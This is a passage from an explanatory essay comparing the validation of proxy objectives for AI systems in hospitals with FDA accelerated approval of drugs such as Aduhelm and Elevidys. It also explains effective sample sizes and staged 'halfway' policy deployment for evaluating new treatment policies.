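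The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows what can happen otherwise. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval because the evidence of clinical benefit was inadequate, but in 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaque from the brain. Plaque removal was supposed to be a surrogate for clinical evidence that did not yet exist, but the FDA relied on it after the clinical evidence had proved inadequate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees called this use of the pathway a "salvage option" and regarded it as a sign that a drug would fail.

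A hospital can meet this condition in an afternoon. Drug companies meet it when they define an estimand under ICH E9(R1). This is much harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model, because users want thousands of different things from the model. The developer could still state a goal for each major use. For medical questions, the goal might be that patients understand their situation and take a sensible next step, which is different from satisfying a rubric.

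The designer should also estimate how far the proxy departs from the real goal, which takes a lot of evidence and work. For blood pressure as a proxy, regulators reviewed evidence from randomised trials with a total of 500,000 patients, and researchers had to examine each class of drug separately.

For AI systems, this may be the hardest condition to meet, because each newly trained policy needs its own check, much as a new class of drug does. A hospital that found 85% agreement between a proxy and survival when comparing doctors' protocols cannot assume the same figure holds for a system trained to maximise that proxy. Software developers can hold back some tests, as SpecBench did, and check the gap for each new system. A hospital with only old records cannot do this, but it can calculate how low the agreement could fall before its decision would change (69% in the example of the two policies)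 and ask whether its doctors are confident that the true agreement is higher.

Then someone has to **measure the true outcome**, and experience with confirmatory trials favours starting early. In Tibau and colleagues' study, indications reached regular approval after a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had started before accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it had not. Patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without one. Similarly, once every ward uses an AI system, a hospital has no comparison group. It could avoid this by introducing the system in randomly chosen wards first and following patients from the first day.

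A long delay is also a warning sign. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, against 3.7 years for the others. This may be partly because large benefits show up sooner, but a company with a weak drug also has little reason to hurry. An AI developer who keeps postponing a study of real outcomes deserves similar suspicion.

A drug stays the same for decades, but developers may replace an AI model within months. By the time a study of two-year survival ends, the hospital may have replaced the system being studied. The study would still help to show whether the proxy was any good, but someone would have to check whether the result applied to the new model.

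Finally, the hospital should be **able and willing to reverse the decision**. It can switch off software faster than a regulator can withdraw a drug, but doing so does not undo harm already done to patients, and staff may be out of practice at making the decisions themselves. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies.

A lack of willingness can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of ability. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points for those on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless granted regular approval for children who could still walk and provisional approval for those who could not. Several patients later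 died of acute liver failure. When the FDA abruptly demanded a halt to shipments, families campaigned to restore access, and the agency partly relented.

The families' case had some merit. Treated children did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up, and parents argued that these mattered to them. If they were right, the trial's main outcome did not fully capture the goal. But that question is much harder to settle once the results are in and people depend on the treatment. A hospital could therefore agree in advance which result would make it switch a system off.

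Reversing a decision also requires knowing what patients would lose. Fleming and Powers describe natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses in short trials. Researchers discovered only after approval that it could cause an often fatal brain infection. Doctors then had trouble judging whether the risk was acceptable, because nobody knew if the drug delayed permanent disability. A proxy that allows smaller and shorter trials leaves less evidence about both the harms and whether the benefits are worth them.

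### Widening the data by repeated deployment

Prasad and colleagues conclude that designing a safe reward necessarily requires repeatedly deploying and evaluating policies, which gradually extends the data towards policies that hospitals can evaluate on their ideal reward. A designer would then accept an evaluable objective only temporarily, and use each deployment to make a more faithful objective evaluable.

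In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 20 decisions each, doctors agreed with the new policy 80% of the time at each decision, and the effective sample size was about 12. The hospital could instead consider a halfway policy that, at each decision, follows the new policy with probability one half and otherwise does what doctors would have done. This policy would take the new policy's action 90% of the time.

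1. The old records give an effective sample size of about 297 for the halfway policy, which may be enough to show that it is reasonably safe.
2. The hospital uses the halfway policy on 1,000 more patients.
3. In the new records, about 122 patients received the new policy's action at all 20 decisions, so the effective sample size for the full policy is now about 122 instead of 12.

The hospital has learned about an unusual policy without deploying one it could not evaluate. If 297 were not enough, it could take smaller steps, though this would require more rounds. The hospital also sets the probability of each action in the new records, as in a randomised trial. The process resembles the remedy that worked for Deshmukh and colleagues, whose evaluator learned alongside the policy.

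Some of the method's limits are medical rather than statistical. Switching at random between two approaches can be worse for a patient than following either one consistently, for instance if one reduces sedation to prepare for weaning and the other increases it again. The halfway policy would then look bad, and the hospital might abandon a full policy that was better than current care. The hospital could instead assign each patient to one policy, but some patients would then receive the full policy before anyone had good evidence about it.

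Repeated deployment also solves only the problem of overlap, because it produces records of new actions but not of outcomes that nobody collects. If the hospital chose vital signs because it had no data on quality of life, it needs to start contacting patients after discharge in the first round. Otherwise, with each round, it will get a more precise estimate of the policy's effect on vital signs, and more confidence to take the next step, without learning how patients fare at home.
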